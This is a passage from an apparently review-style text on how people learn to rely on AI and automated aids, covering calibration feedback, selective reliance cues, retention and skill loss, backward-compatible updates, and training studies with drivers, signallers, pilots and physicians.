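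### Two studies of self-confidence with and without an AI

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and similar feedback. In their first study, 128 people each made 20 predictions without AI and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had fitted the result. They were classed as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. By this rule, 116 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

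With only 20 answers, a person whose true accuracy and average confidence are both 70% would fall outside the five-point band almost half the time by chance. But chance would make about as many people look underconfident as overconfident, so it cannot explain a ratio of 116 to one. The labels for single answers are less trustworthy. A perfectly calibrated person is wrong on one in five of the answers they give with 80% confidence, and each time they will be told that they were overconfident.

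In the second study, 159 people made the same 20 predictions with feedback and then saw a summary of their confidence and accuracy. They then made another 20 without feedback. A third of them worked alone, and a third saw an AI's prediction after giving their own. The rest got AI help in a form that depended on their earlier confidence and accuracy.

| Group (53 people each) | Accuracy with feedback, no AI | Accuracy afterwards | Overconfident at first | Overconfident afterwards |
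|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42 | 44 |
| AI after own answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49 | 25 |
| Personalised AI help | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49 | 34 |

Without AI, people were no more accurate and no less overconfident after the feedback than during it. Both groups with AI were significantly more accurate than the group without it. The personalised help had no measurable advantage over the standard help, and it varied little from person to person, since 46 of the 53 people were overconfident in the same way and got the same treatment.

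Cau and Spano attribute the gains to people agreeing with the AI and copying its confidence rather than judging its advice critically. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases, and its confidence was designed to match its accuracy closely. Anyone who copied both would have scored 75% and looked well calibrated. When the AI was wrong, overconfident people who saw its prediction after making their own gave the same wrong final answer 86% of the time. Following an AI that does better than oneself is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the feedback taught people to judge their own ability. Everyone in the study received the feedback, so the results can't show how people would have used the AI without it.

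Cau and Spano also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards an AI's and stayed there after the AI was removed. A user can therefore keep an AI's level of confidence without having its accuracy. Feedback about confidence doesn't always work, even while people are receiving it. In a 2025 training study by Martin and Mandel, neither of two kinds of feedback reduced overconfidence.

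### Feedback on the person and feedback on the aid

Ma and colleagues gave people feedback only about themselves. The tutorial by He and colleagues showed people their own errors together with the AI's, so we can't tell from its results which information changed their behaviour. This matters because the two kinds of feedback correct different mistakes. A moderator who overrates their own judgement needs to see their own results, while one who thinks the program never fails on long reviews needs to see the program's.

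A fair comparison would randomly assign people to see their own results, the aid's results, both or neither, and then test them without any feedback. When a person and the aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, telling the person they were wrong also reveals that the aid was right. Giving feedback on the person alone therefore requires practice cases without the aid, as in Ma and colleagues' comparison of the three methods, while giving feedback on the aid alone requires cases that the person watches without answering.

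### Using self-confidence to decide when a learner gets help

A training system can also respond to a learner's confidence without commenting on it. In *A Heuristic Strategy for Cognitive State-based Feedback Control to Accelerate Human Learning* (Yuh, Byeon and colleagues, 2022), 40 people at Purdue University had 20 attempts to learn to land a simulated quadrotor drone. On some attempts, an automatic controller helped by supplying 10% of the control input. After every attempt, participants saw their score and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

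For half of the learners, the system gave help based on both score and confidence. Learners whose scores were steadily low and whose confidence was low got help on the next two attempts. Those with equally low scores but high confidence flew once alone, then got help twice. Yuh and colleagues reasoned that the contrast would show these learners that they still needed help. Learners whose scores were good or rising sharply flew alone. For the other 20 learners, the system gave help after a low score and none after a high one, whatever their confidence.

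People whose confidence counted scored 732 out of 1,000 on average, compared with 634 for the others, and their confidence rose and fell with their performance more often. Yuh and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million for the scores, but they treat around 750 attempts by 40 people as independent, which greatly overstates the certainty. The test also seems to include attempts with help.

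The last five attempts, which everybody flew alone, are a better measure of learning. The group whose confidence counted did better here too, and more consistently. But this analysis left out five people from one group and eight from the other because they failed to reach the landing pad at least three times in five.

It is also unclear how much the use of confidence contributed to the benefit. Confidence made little difference to who got help, except when scores were steadily low. The system that used it also reacted to large changes in score, which the simpler one ignored, and that difference alone could have produced the benefit. Since learners couldn't refuse the help or ask for it, the experiment shows how well they learned to land, not how well they learned to rely on a controller.

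### Prompting people who are about to rely wrongly

A reliance cue is information, such as an aid's confidence, that helps someone decide whether to follow the aid in a particular case. Showing cues all the time has drawbacks. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people kept over-relying on a system even though the display always showed its reliability, and changed only when an extra signal drew their attention. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) therefore built a system that predicts when a cue will help, described in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*.

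Their participants had to identify the characters in 60 distorted images. For each image they chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave the image to an AI, which was right about half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence. Before each choice, a model looked at the person's earlier choices and at the cues they had seen, and predicted how likely they were to leave this image to the AI, once with the cue and once without it. The system then compared both predictions with the AI's chance of success:

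gap without cue = difference between the chance of choosing the AI without the cue and the AI's chance of success

gap with cue = difference between the chance of choosing the AI with the cue and the AI's chance of success

The system showed the cue if this would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of being correct and the person's predicted chance of choosing the AI by more than a set threshold. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of reading an image correctly, and the model predicts that a person will choose the AI 40% of the time without the cue and 80% of the time with it. The cue would reduce the gap from 50 percentage points to 10, so it is worth showing. If the person would choose the AI 85% of the time without the cue and 88% with it, the gap would shrink only from 5 points to 2, and the system could leave the cue out.

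Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on the choices of 151 people who had seen cues at random, and it predicted choices correctly about 82% of the time. They then tested the selective cues on 52 new people. With random cues, people made worse choices when they saw fewer cues, but with selective cues, the number of cues made little difference. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which took part at different times, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the groups.

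The target is questionable. If the AI has a 70% chance of success on each of several images that look alike to the user, choosing it 70% of the time brings the gap to zero, but the user's choices would match what the AI can do more often if they always chose it. The formula also leaves out how well the user would read the image alone. For moderators A and B, a better prompt would compare the program's chance of being right with their own.

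With such prompts, two people looking at the same image could see different cues, but the AI would analyse the image in the same way for both. The prompts need a record of each person's choices, though, so they share some of the data and privacy problems of an aid that adapts its advice to the user.

### When the prompts stop

Prompts could teach people something lasting, or only influence each choice as they make it. Fukuchi and Yamada describe an example that suggests some learning. One person saw that the AI was very confident about the first image, then correctly left the next three to it without seeing any cue. But they chose this example to show the method succeeding, and the person was still using a system that could prompt them at any time.

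Prompts could even make people less careful, because users may stop thinking when no prompt appears. Suppose a moderator wrongly accepts ten labels in every hundred reviews, and prompts would prevent eight of these errors. If the moderator gradually stops checking labels that come without a prompt, the errors they would make unaided could rise to 20 per hundred. Prompts that still catch 80% would leave four errors, which looks like an improvement on the original ten. If the prompts then failed, the moderator would make 20 errors, twice as many as before prompts were introduced.

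An employer who can keep the prompts running may accept that risk. If the prompts are only part of a training course, the employer needs to know whether, after they stop, moderators rely on the program better than those who never had them. Cau and Spano's group without AI faced a comparable test when its feedback stopped, and participants' confidence was no closer to their accuracy than before.

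## Whether learned reliance lasts, transfers and survives changes to the system

Moderators A and B may go on using the program for years after a course or a set of prompts ends. What they learned will keep helping them only if they remember it and it stays true. It may stop being true if the supplier updates the program or if the moderators' own skill rises or falls. They may also apply what they learned to other tasks, where it doesn't fit.

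### Testing after a delay

Many reliance experiments are short. Li and Steyvers' participants, who learned to read an AI system's confidence scores, typically finished in about nine minutes, so the results are little evidence of what people would retain a month later. Two other studies tested people after a delay. The process-control experiment tested 45 people a week after training, and the school workshop on AI tested its pupils two days afterwards.

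Neither study shows how quickly the effects of training fade. The process-control group showed automation bias after a week, but this may not be due to forgetting, because training with missed faults also failed to protect Bahner and colleagues' students against wrong diagnoses. None of the experiments below on transfer, changing reliability and AI help tested people after a delay.

To measure forgetting, a trainer could calculate RAIR and RSR straight after the course and again three months later. The trainer would also need an untrained group that had used the program for the same three months. Untrained users learn from real failures, as Bahner and colleagues' warning-only group did, so the benefit of a course can disappear because they catch up, even if the trained users forget nothing.

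People can also learn the wrong lesson from everyday work. Suppose moderator A learned in training that the program is right on 60% of short reviews. At work, A assumes that a label was right unless somebody complains, and only one wrong label in ten leads to a complaint. In a hundred short reviews, the program gets 40 wrong but A hears about only four, so it seems to be right 96% of the time. After a few months, A could start following the program on every kind of review.

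### From one task to another

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry their expectations of an AI system from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people recruited online used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. On each of the ten trials per task, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. Before each task and after every trial, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

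When someone's last estimate of the AI's accuracy in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next task was 3 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. If one person finished the picture task believing that the AI was 85% accurate, and another finished the grammar task believing that it was 35% accurate, their expectations for travel plans would differ by 15 to 22 points before either had seen any.

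Some of this apparent carry-over may reflect people's general trust in automation. Their first estimates in each task were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale, so people with high trust would tend to give high estimates in two successive tasks even if they had learned nothing from the first. The main analysis allows for each person's general level, which may be why its figure is lower than the simpler one. The varying task order provides firmer evidence of carry-over, because the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's first estimates in the next. It did not improve the prediction once the analysis included people's own last estimates from the previous task.

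Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems strict, because someone who doesn't know how much an assistant's abilities vary can reasonably expect it to do well at a second task if it did well at the first. But that expectation will mislead them when the assistant's abilities are as uneven as they were in this study.

Ten trials were often too few to correct a wrong expectation, because people changed their estimates slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes:

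Bayesian change = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one. The person's starting estimate counts as much as n past cases. Biswas and colleagues worked out n by asking people how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate. For example, someone who starts at 70% with an n of 10 should lower their estimate by 0.70 ÷ 11, or 6.4 percentage points, if the AI's first answer is wrong.

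On average, people moved about half as far as the rule prescribes. Someone with an n of 10 who starts 15 points too high would, on average, still be 7.5 points too high after ten trials if they followed the rule, and about 11 points too high if they moved half as far. People may have moved somewhat more than half as far, because random error in the answers used to calculate n would make them appear to move less than they did.

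People who expected more of the AI were more likely to let it answer, and those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to. Based on the fitted values, a carry-over of 15 to 22 points would raise the chance of letting the AI answer from 50% to between 57% and 60%. This effect is modest, but it applies before the person has any evidence about the new task.

A trainer who shows moderators that the program does badly on short reviews may therefore lower their expectations of a new function, such as one that detects duplicate reviews. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment did not generalise in this way from the alarm to the diagnoses, but the experiment recorded which readings they checked, not what they believed. A trainer would prefer trainees to transfer a method, such as looking for the types of case on which an aid fails. Biswas and colleagues didn't teach a method,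 so we can't tell from their experiment whether one would transfer.

### When the aid gets better or worse

In experiments by Heather Neyedli of Dalhousie University and several colleagues, people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. Over the course of 300 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Because there were only two possible answers, 50% accuracy was no better than guessing.

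Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran the first experiments, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, then added a direct measure of how often people followed the aid. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told people the right answer after every picture.

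| Experiment | Feedback | Trust as the aid got worse | Trust as the aid improved from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Steady | Steady, at the same level |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Steady | Steady, at a lower level |

The experiments had conflicting results for the worsening aid, but trust did not rise in any of them as the aid improved from 50%. Rittenberg and colleagues also tested an aid that improved from 70% to 100%, and trust in it did rise. They conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system, and suggest that people start using an aid only when it is reliable enough.

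People's behavior changed more than their self-reports did. In the 2024 experiment, participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then switch. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched when the aid disagreed with them. Over the session, this rate rose by about 10 percentage points with the improving aid and fell by about 15 with the worsening one, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50 points. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant on its own.

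People could switch to an aid's answers more often after it improves even if nobody noticed the change. Suppose someone judges 100 pictures. They are sure of 50 answers and get 90% of those right, and are unsure of the other 50 and get 50% of those right. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its answer if they are unsure and keep their own if they are sure. An aid that guesses disagrees with sure and unsure answers equally often, so they switch in 50% of disagreements. A perfect aid disagrees only when they are wrong, which happens with 25 unsure answers and five sure ones, so they switch in 83% of disagreements. They appear to have learned that the aid improved, although they followed the same rule throughout.

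More surprisingly, feedback didn't help. In the 2025 experiment, people who had started with a perfect aid still trusted it more than the other group did at the end, when it was right only half the time and they had seen every correct answer. Their accuracy followed the aid's, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign of complacency. This would happen if people's reliance never changed. For example, someone who is 65% accurate alone and takes the aid's answer on a random 40% of pictures will be right 59% of the time with an aid that is 50% accurate and 79% of the time with a perfect one.

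People may be slow to notice a change partly because they judge an aid by its whole record. By the end of these experiments, the aid had been right on 75% of pictures overall in both groups, although its current accuracy was 50% in one and 100% in the other. The whole record is the best guide to a system that stays fixed, but after a change the old results make it misleading, and the more of them a person has seen, the longer this lasts. If a moderator has seen a system label 1,000 short reviews with 60% accuracy and then switches to a version that is 80% accurate, it will take another 1,000 reviews for the average to reach 70%. Telling people about a change helps, as it did in Gibo and colleagues' experiment with the guiding force.

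### Updates that upset what users have learned

A software update can suddenly change how an aid behaves. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied whether an update is compatible with users' earlier experience, meaning that it avoids errors the old version didn't make. A shorter paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI. The workers gradually learned which kinds of object the AI got wrong, and learned this more easily when its errors followed a simple rule without exceptions.

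An update then made Marvin more accurate. Workers and Marvin together did better than before if the new version still made errors on the same kinds of object, but worse if it made errors on new kinds. Their results later stabilised again.

The same thing could happen to moderator A. Suppose an update lowers the review program's accuracy on long reviews from 95% to 80%, but raises it on short ones from 60% to 90%. A has learned to follow the program only on long reviews, while B always follows it.

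| | Program alone | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 77.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| New version, old habits | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| New version, best rule | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The program improves by 7.5 points, but A does 7.5 points worse because A now follows it where it has become worse and overrules it where it has become better. B, who has learned nothing about the program's errors, gets the full benefit immediately. The more closely users fit their reliance to one version, the more an incompatible update can harm their performance.

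A simple measure of compatibility is

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The old program gets 77.5 of every hundred reviews right. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, the new program also gets 65 of those 77.5 right, a compatibility of 0.84 (65/77.5). A different update could reach the same 85% accuracy with a compatibility of 1 by keeping every right answer and raising accuracy on short reviews to 75%. With old habits, A would then stay at 82.5%, but could gain 2.5 points by learning to follow the program on short reviews too.

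Bansal and colleagues found that existing machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed retraining a system with an extra penalty for new errors, which we can write as

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but may make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user. Across eight versions of the method, the average effect ranged from a loss of 6.4% to a gain of 10.2%, with wide variation between users. The supplier of a generic system can't do this, since every user gets the same new errors.

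### When the user's own skill changes

A user's reliance can also become inappropriate while the system stays the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on a series of fraction or reading problems. Some could ask for help from GPT-5, which had each problem's solution, while others worked alone. Liu and colleagues then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

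| Final problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, always alone | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, always alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24). The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had the AI. In the second experiment, they excluded people using a test without AI, which removed similar proportions of both groups.

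Ten to 15 minutes of AI help probably didn't erase anyone's knowledge of fractions. The people who worked alone had more practice, and those who lost the AI may have been briefly less willing to try, like the learners who try less hard when a robot corrects their errors. The test had only three problems and came right after the help ended, so the experiments can't show whether the difference would last.

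How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the result, though the groups had done about equally well before the help began. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, report a similar pattern, also correlational, from Connect Four and Othello puzzles. Thinking aloud to the assistant correlated with better play later without it (0.36), and asking for solutions correlated with worse play (−0.22).

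AI help doesn't always leave people worse at a task once it ends. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny, Mayer and colleagues had 189 people play a game of catching moving objects, with or without suggestions about where to click next. The suggestions raised scores by about 10%. When the suggestions stopped, scores fell, but not measurably below those of people who had played just as long without help. Karny and colleagues suggest that people have less thinking to hand over to an assistant in a fast perceptual task like this one than in a strategic task.

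If a user's skill does fall, the right rule for relying on the aid may change. The two groups in Liu and colleagues' second experiment solved 77% and 71% of problems alone. If an aid solved 74% of similar problems, someone who solves 77% should trust their own answers over the aid's, while someone who solves 71% should follow the aid.

When a user's skill declines, changing the rule for when to follow the program recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In the earlier example, moderator A's accuracy on short reviews falls to 55%. With the old rule, A's overall accuracy drops from 82.5% to 75%. If a trainer persuades A to follow the program on every review, it rises to 77.5%. A's reliance is then appropriate again, but A is still five percentage points less accurate than before and can recover the rest only by regaining the lost skill. A study that measured only whether reliance was appropriate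 would miss this loss, because appropriate reliance is judged against the user's current skill.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who rarely work alone never learn what they can do, which would make a loss of skill harder to notice.

### How often to retrain

The need for retraining is clearest when the program is updated. Before moderators start using a new version, a trainer can run both versions on the same old reviews and see which labels change. In the incompatible update, where the two versions' errors are unrelated, 12.5% of labels would change from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. Moderators could practise on these, but the trainer would also have to tell them the new accuracy for long and short reviews, or they might think the program had changed on every case. Running the same old reviews through the program every week would reveal many updates that the supplier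 doesn't announce.

AI models can change between one training course and the next. In papers from the same year, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 in their experiments and Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5. A trainer who had identified where GPT-5 makes errors would have to check whether GPT-5.5 makes the same ones before teaching its users about them.

Gradual changes, such as forgetting or loss of skill, are harder to schedule. Suppose that every week since the last course adds d errors to a moderator's weekly total, and that a course costs as much as c errors. With T weeks between courses, the average weekly cost is c ÷ T for the courses plus d × T ÷ 2 for the extra errors. This is lowest when

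T = √(2c ÷ d)

If a course costs as much as 50 errors and the weekly number of errors rises by one each week after it, the best interval between courses is ten weeks. If the number rises by only a quarter of an error each week, the best interval is 20 weeks. The estimate of this rise, d, needn't be very precise, since a fourfold mistake only doubles or halves the interval. But a test given only on the day of the course can't measure d, so people have to be tested again later.

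An employer could measure whether learned reliance lasts by giving moderators 40 old reviews each month, with the program's labels but without the correct answers. One moderator's score would have a standard error of about six points, so a single bad month would be weak evidence of a decline. The average of 20 moderators would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a steady decline of a few points. If each moderator also judged some reviews without the labels, the employer could tell whether they needed another lesson about the program or more practice judging reviews without it.

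## Training pilots, drivers and clinicians

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online recruits who worked for about an hour on a task they had just learned. Pilots, drivers and clinicians may use the same automated system for years, and can injure someone if they rely on it wrongly. Their training varies widely. Airline pilots train in simulators throughout their careers, but someone who buys a car with automated steering may get only an owner's manual, and many clinicians start using an AI system without taking a course.

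### Flying by hand and managing the automation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, recommends in a 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management that airlines train pilots to fly by hand, manage the automated systems, monitor the aircraft's path and control its energy, meaning its combination of speed and height. Airlines don't have to follow the circular, but FAA rules require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

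Pilots need both manual skill and knowledge of the automation. A pilot who flies well by hand can still fail to notice that the automatic throttle has stopped holding the speed, and a pilot who notices must still be able to correct it. Loss of skill is also a concern in medicine. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists who routinely used AI became worse at detection without it.

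We can't tell from the FAA's recommendations how much such training improves pilots' reliance. Evidence about trust in working systems is also scarce. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes a qualitative study of test pilots' trust in a prototype collision-avoidance system. False alarms, the system's performance, its transparency and the pilots' familiarity with the manoeuvre influenced their trust, but the researchers did not examine how much this trust affected the pilots' use of the system.

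### What railway signallers said about understanding

Balfe and colleagues investigated that question on the railway. Automated Route Setting chooses and sets routes for trains, and had run on parts of the UK network for decades when they studied it. Signallers monitor the system and can set a route before it does, block it from part of the track, or switch it off.

The researchers observed 21 signallers for 90 minutes each and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. All had at least five years' experience with the system. The researchers observed three signallers twice. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system. On average, they spent 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening, but the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers at the same workstation differed considerably, even though they handled almost the same timetable.

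Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most at similar workstations to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also reported more trust in it. How much signallers monitored the system was unrelated to their answers. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more for trust in real safety-critical systems than laboratory studies suggest. This is plausible because differences in reliability can't explain much of the variation in trust when everyone uses the same highly reliable system.

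But signallers' confidence in their understanding may not reflect how well they understood the system. Those who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the system gave explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not show which route it will set next, so some of their answers may reflect a generally favourable opinion. The comparison involved only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers found nine significant differences across 19 statements and three kinds of activity, and we would expect about three by chance.

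The researchers treated interventions as disuse, but did not assess whether each one helped or delayed trains. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, at the same workstation and with no reported disruption. A trainer could test understanding more directly by asking signallers to predict the system's next route. The trainer could then teach some of them how it chooses routes and see whether they intervene at better times.

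### Drivers who know more about the automation

Drivers often have to learn about a system without an instructor. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, gives antilock brakes as an example. Some drivers who didn't know how the brakes behaved were surprised and inadvertently kept them from working properly. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators advises covering what driver-assistance systems can and can't do, how to engage and disengage them, and the risk of over-reliance. A manual can explain all this, but drivers also have to apply it while driving.

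In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) compared an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial with general information about the system. Their 24 participants then drove a simulator with two levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car signals.

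The manual and the tutorial both improved knowledge. When asked whether Level 3 had a speed limit, people who had read the manual gave an average rating of 6.3 on a seven-point scale and those who had taken the tutorial gave 6.1, compared with 4.0 for those given general information. They were also less likely to think, wrongly, that Level 2 had the same limit.

The experimenters then rated how well people changed between levels, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (needed help).

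| Change of level | General information | Owner's manual | Interactive tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Teaching helped people switch the automation on, but it did not help them step down from Level 3 to Level 2, even though the tutorial included a question about that change. Neither teaching method was consistently better, and with about eight people in each group, the differences are very uncertain. *What and how to tell beforehand* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up simulator experiment with 80 people. Those who received some teaching came to understand the automation more accurately, but how well they performed at first depended on the kind of teaching.

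Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, tested whether drivers would switch automation on only where it was safe. They gave 15 drivers no training, 15 an owner's manual and 15 a new online course. The course used an acronym for the steps needed to activate the system and 20 video clips of road scenes, each followed by questions and feedback. All the drivers then faced safe and unsafe conditions in a simulator.

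Drivers who had read the manual or taken the course made better decisions about when to activate the automation than untrained drivers. Those who took the course also understood the conditions better than those who read the manual, and found the decisions easier. But Merriman and colleagues describe the two trained groups as performing equally well at activation, so the course group's greater knowledge did not clearly improve that behaviour.

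The mix of clips could also have taught drivers to be too reluctant to use automation. Seventeen of the 20 showed unsafe conditions, so a trainee who always answered "unsafe" would have been right 85% of the time. The simulator test included safe roads too, which helps distinguish good judgement from simple reluctance.

### Better knowledge and better takeovers

None of these results shows that drivers take over better in an emergency. In Forster and colleagues' 2019 experiment, drivers started every change of automation level themselves. Merriman and colleagues concentrated on activation because the automation in their study was supposed to bring the car to a safe stop if necessary. A driver who knows that automation can't handle roadworks still has to notice the roadworks, work out what is happening and steer correctly in the time available.

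Practice with takeover requests addresses this problem more directly. Merriman and colleagues cite several earlier driving studies, including Hergeth and colleagues (2017), as evidence that preparing drivers can improve takeovers. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (2020), Shaw, Large and Burnett developed a routine called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"), which focuses on the moment when a driver takes back control.

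In a thesis on driver education, Feinauer tested game-like instruction with 65 people in a simulator and reported better motivation, understanding and reliance behaviour. But better reliance doesn't necessarily mean that drivers can handle a takeover well.

Drivers need to retain their training and apply it to new situations, and Miller proposed an experiment that would test both as well as knowledge. One group would practise only ordinary driving, while another would also practise rare and extreme situations, including false alarms and hazards the automation misses. Both groups would face familiar and new situations about a month later, but Miller reported no results.

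### What clinical experience changes

Clinicians usually have far more practice at their task than the participants in laboratory studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how experience affects reliance. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

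The table shows the percentage of mammograms that radiologists classified correctly. The last column is an estimate of their overall accuracy on the later 40 mammograms, calculated as an average of the first two columns weighted by the proportions of right and wrong suggestions.

| Experience | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
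| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

More experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones classified fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The less experienced groups would have classified more mammograms correctly overall (70%) if they had always followed the suggestion, so they rejected some correct suggestions as well as following wrong ones. However, the suggestions were artificial and wrong unusually often, so these percentages do not measure how often radiologists would make such errors in practice.

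### The trial of AI-trained physicians

The trial that AI-Rx used to argue against training was *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). Its 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

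| Measure | Error-free recommendations (22 physicians) | Errors in half of the recommendations (22 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect was probably larger on the cases that contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong recommendations reduced the share of correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three from about 90% to 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

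*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* accurately cites the results as evidence that AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. But the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, confirms that there was no untrained group, so the trial can't show how much the course reduced the bias.

Researchers could test whether training reduces the harm from wrong advice by comparing trained and untrained physicians, giving some in each group correct advice and others partly wrong advice. Suppose the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 percentage points and trained physicians' scores by 14. At the precision of Qazi and colleagues' trial, a study with those four groups would need about 320 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point benefit.

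Researchers may have trouble recruiting physicians for the untrained groups. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, a 2026 study, tested doctors before and after a tailored course but did not include people who used AI without training. Its researchers expected few doctors to repeat the long tests without the course as an incentive. Researchers could instead promise everybody the course, then randomly choose half to take the final test before receiving it.

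### Trained physicians who use too little good advice

A course needs to address more than over-reliance. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 trained physicians completed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could use it.

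These physicians seem to have missed some of the model's good advice, although part of the gap may come from how they wrote up their answers. A course that taught them only to be more sceptical could have widened the gap. Again, everyone had received training, so the trial shows the benefit of access to the model, not of the course.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed, and the researchers concluded that students could not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The study had no comparison group without the lecture.

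People can also make the same mistake as an AI system without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. A trainer who counted all 29 matches as over-reliance would greatly overstate the problem.

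### Helping trained physicians during the case

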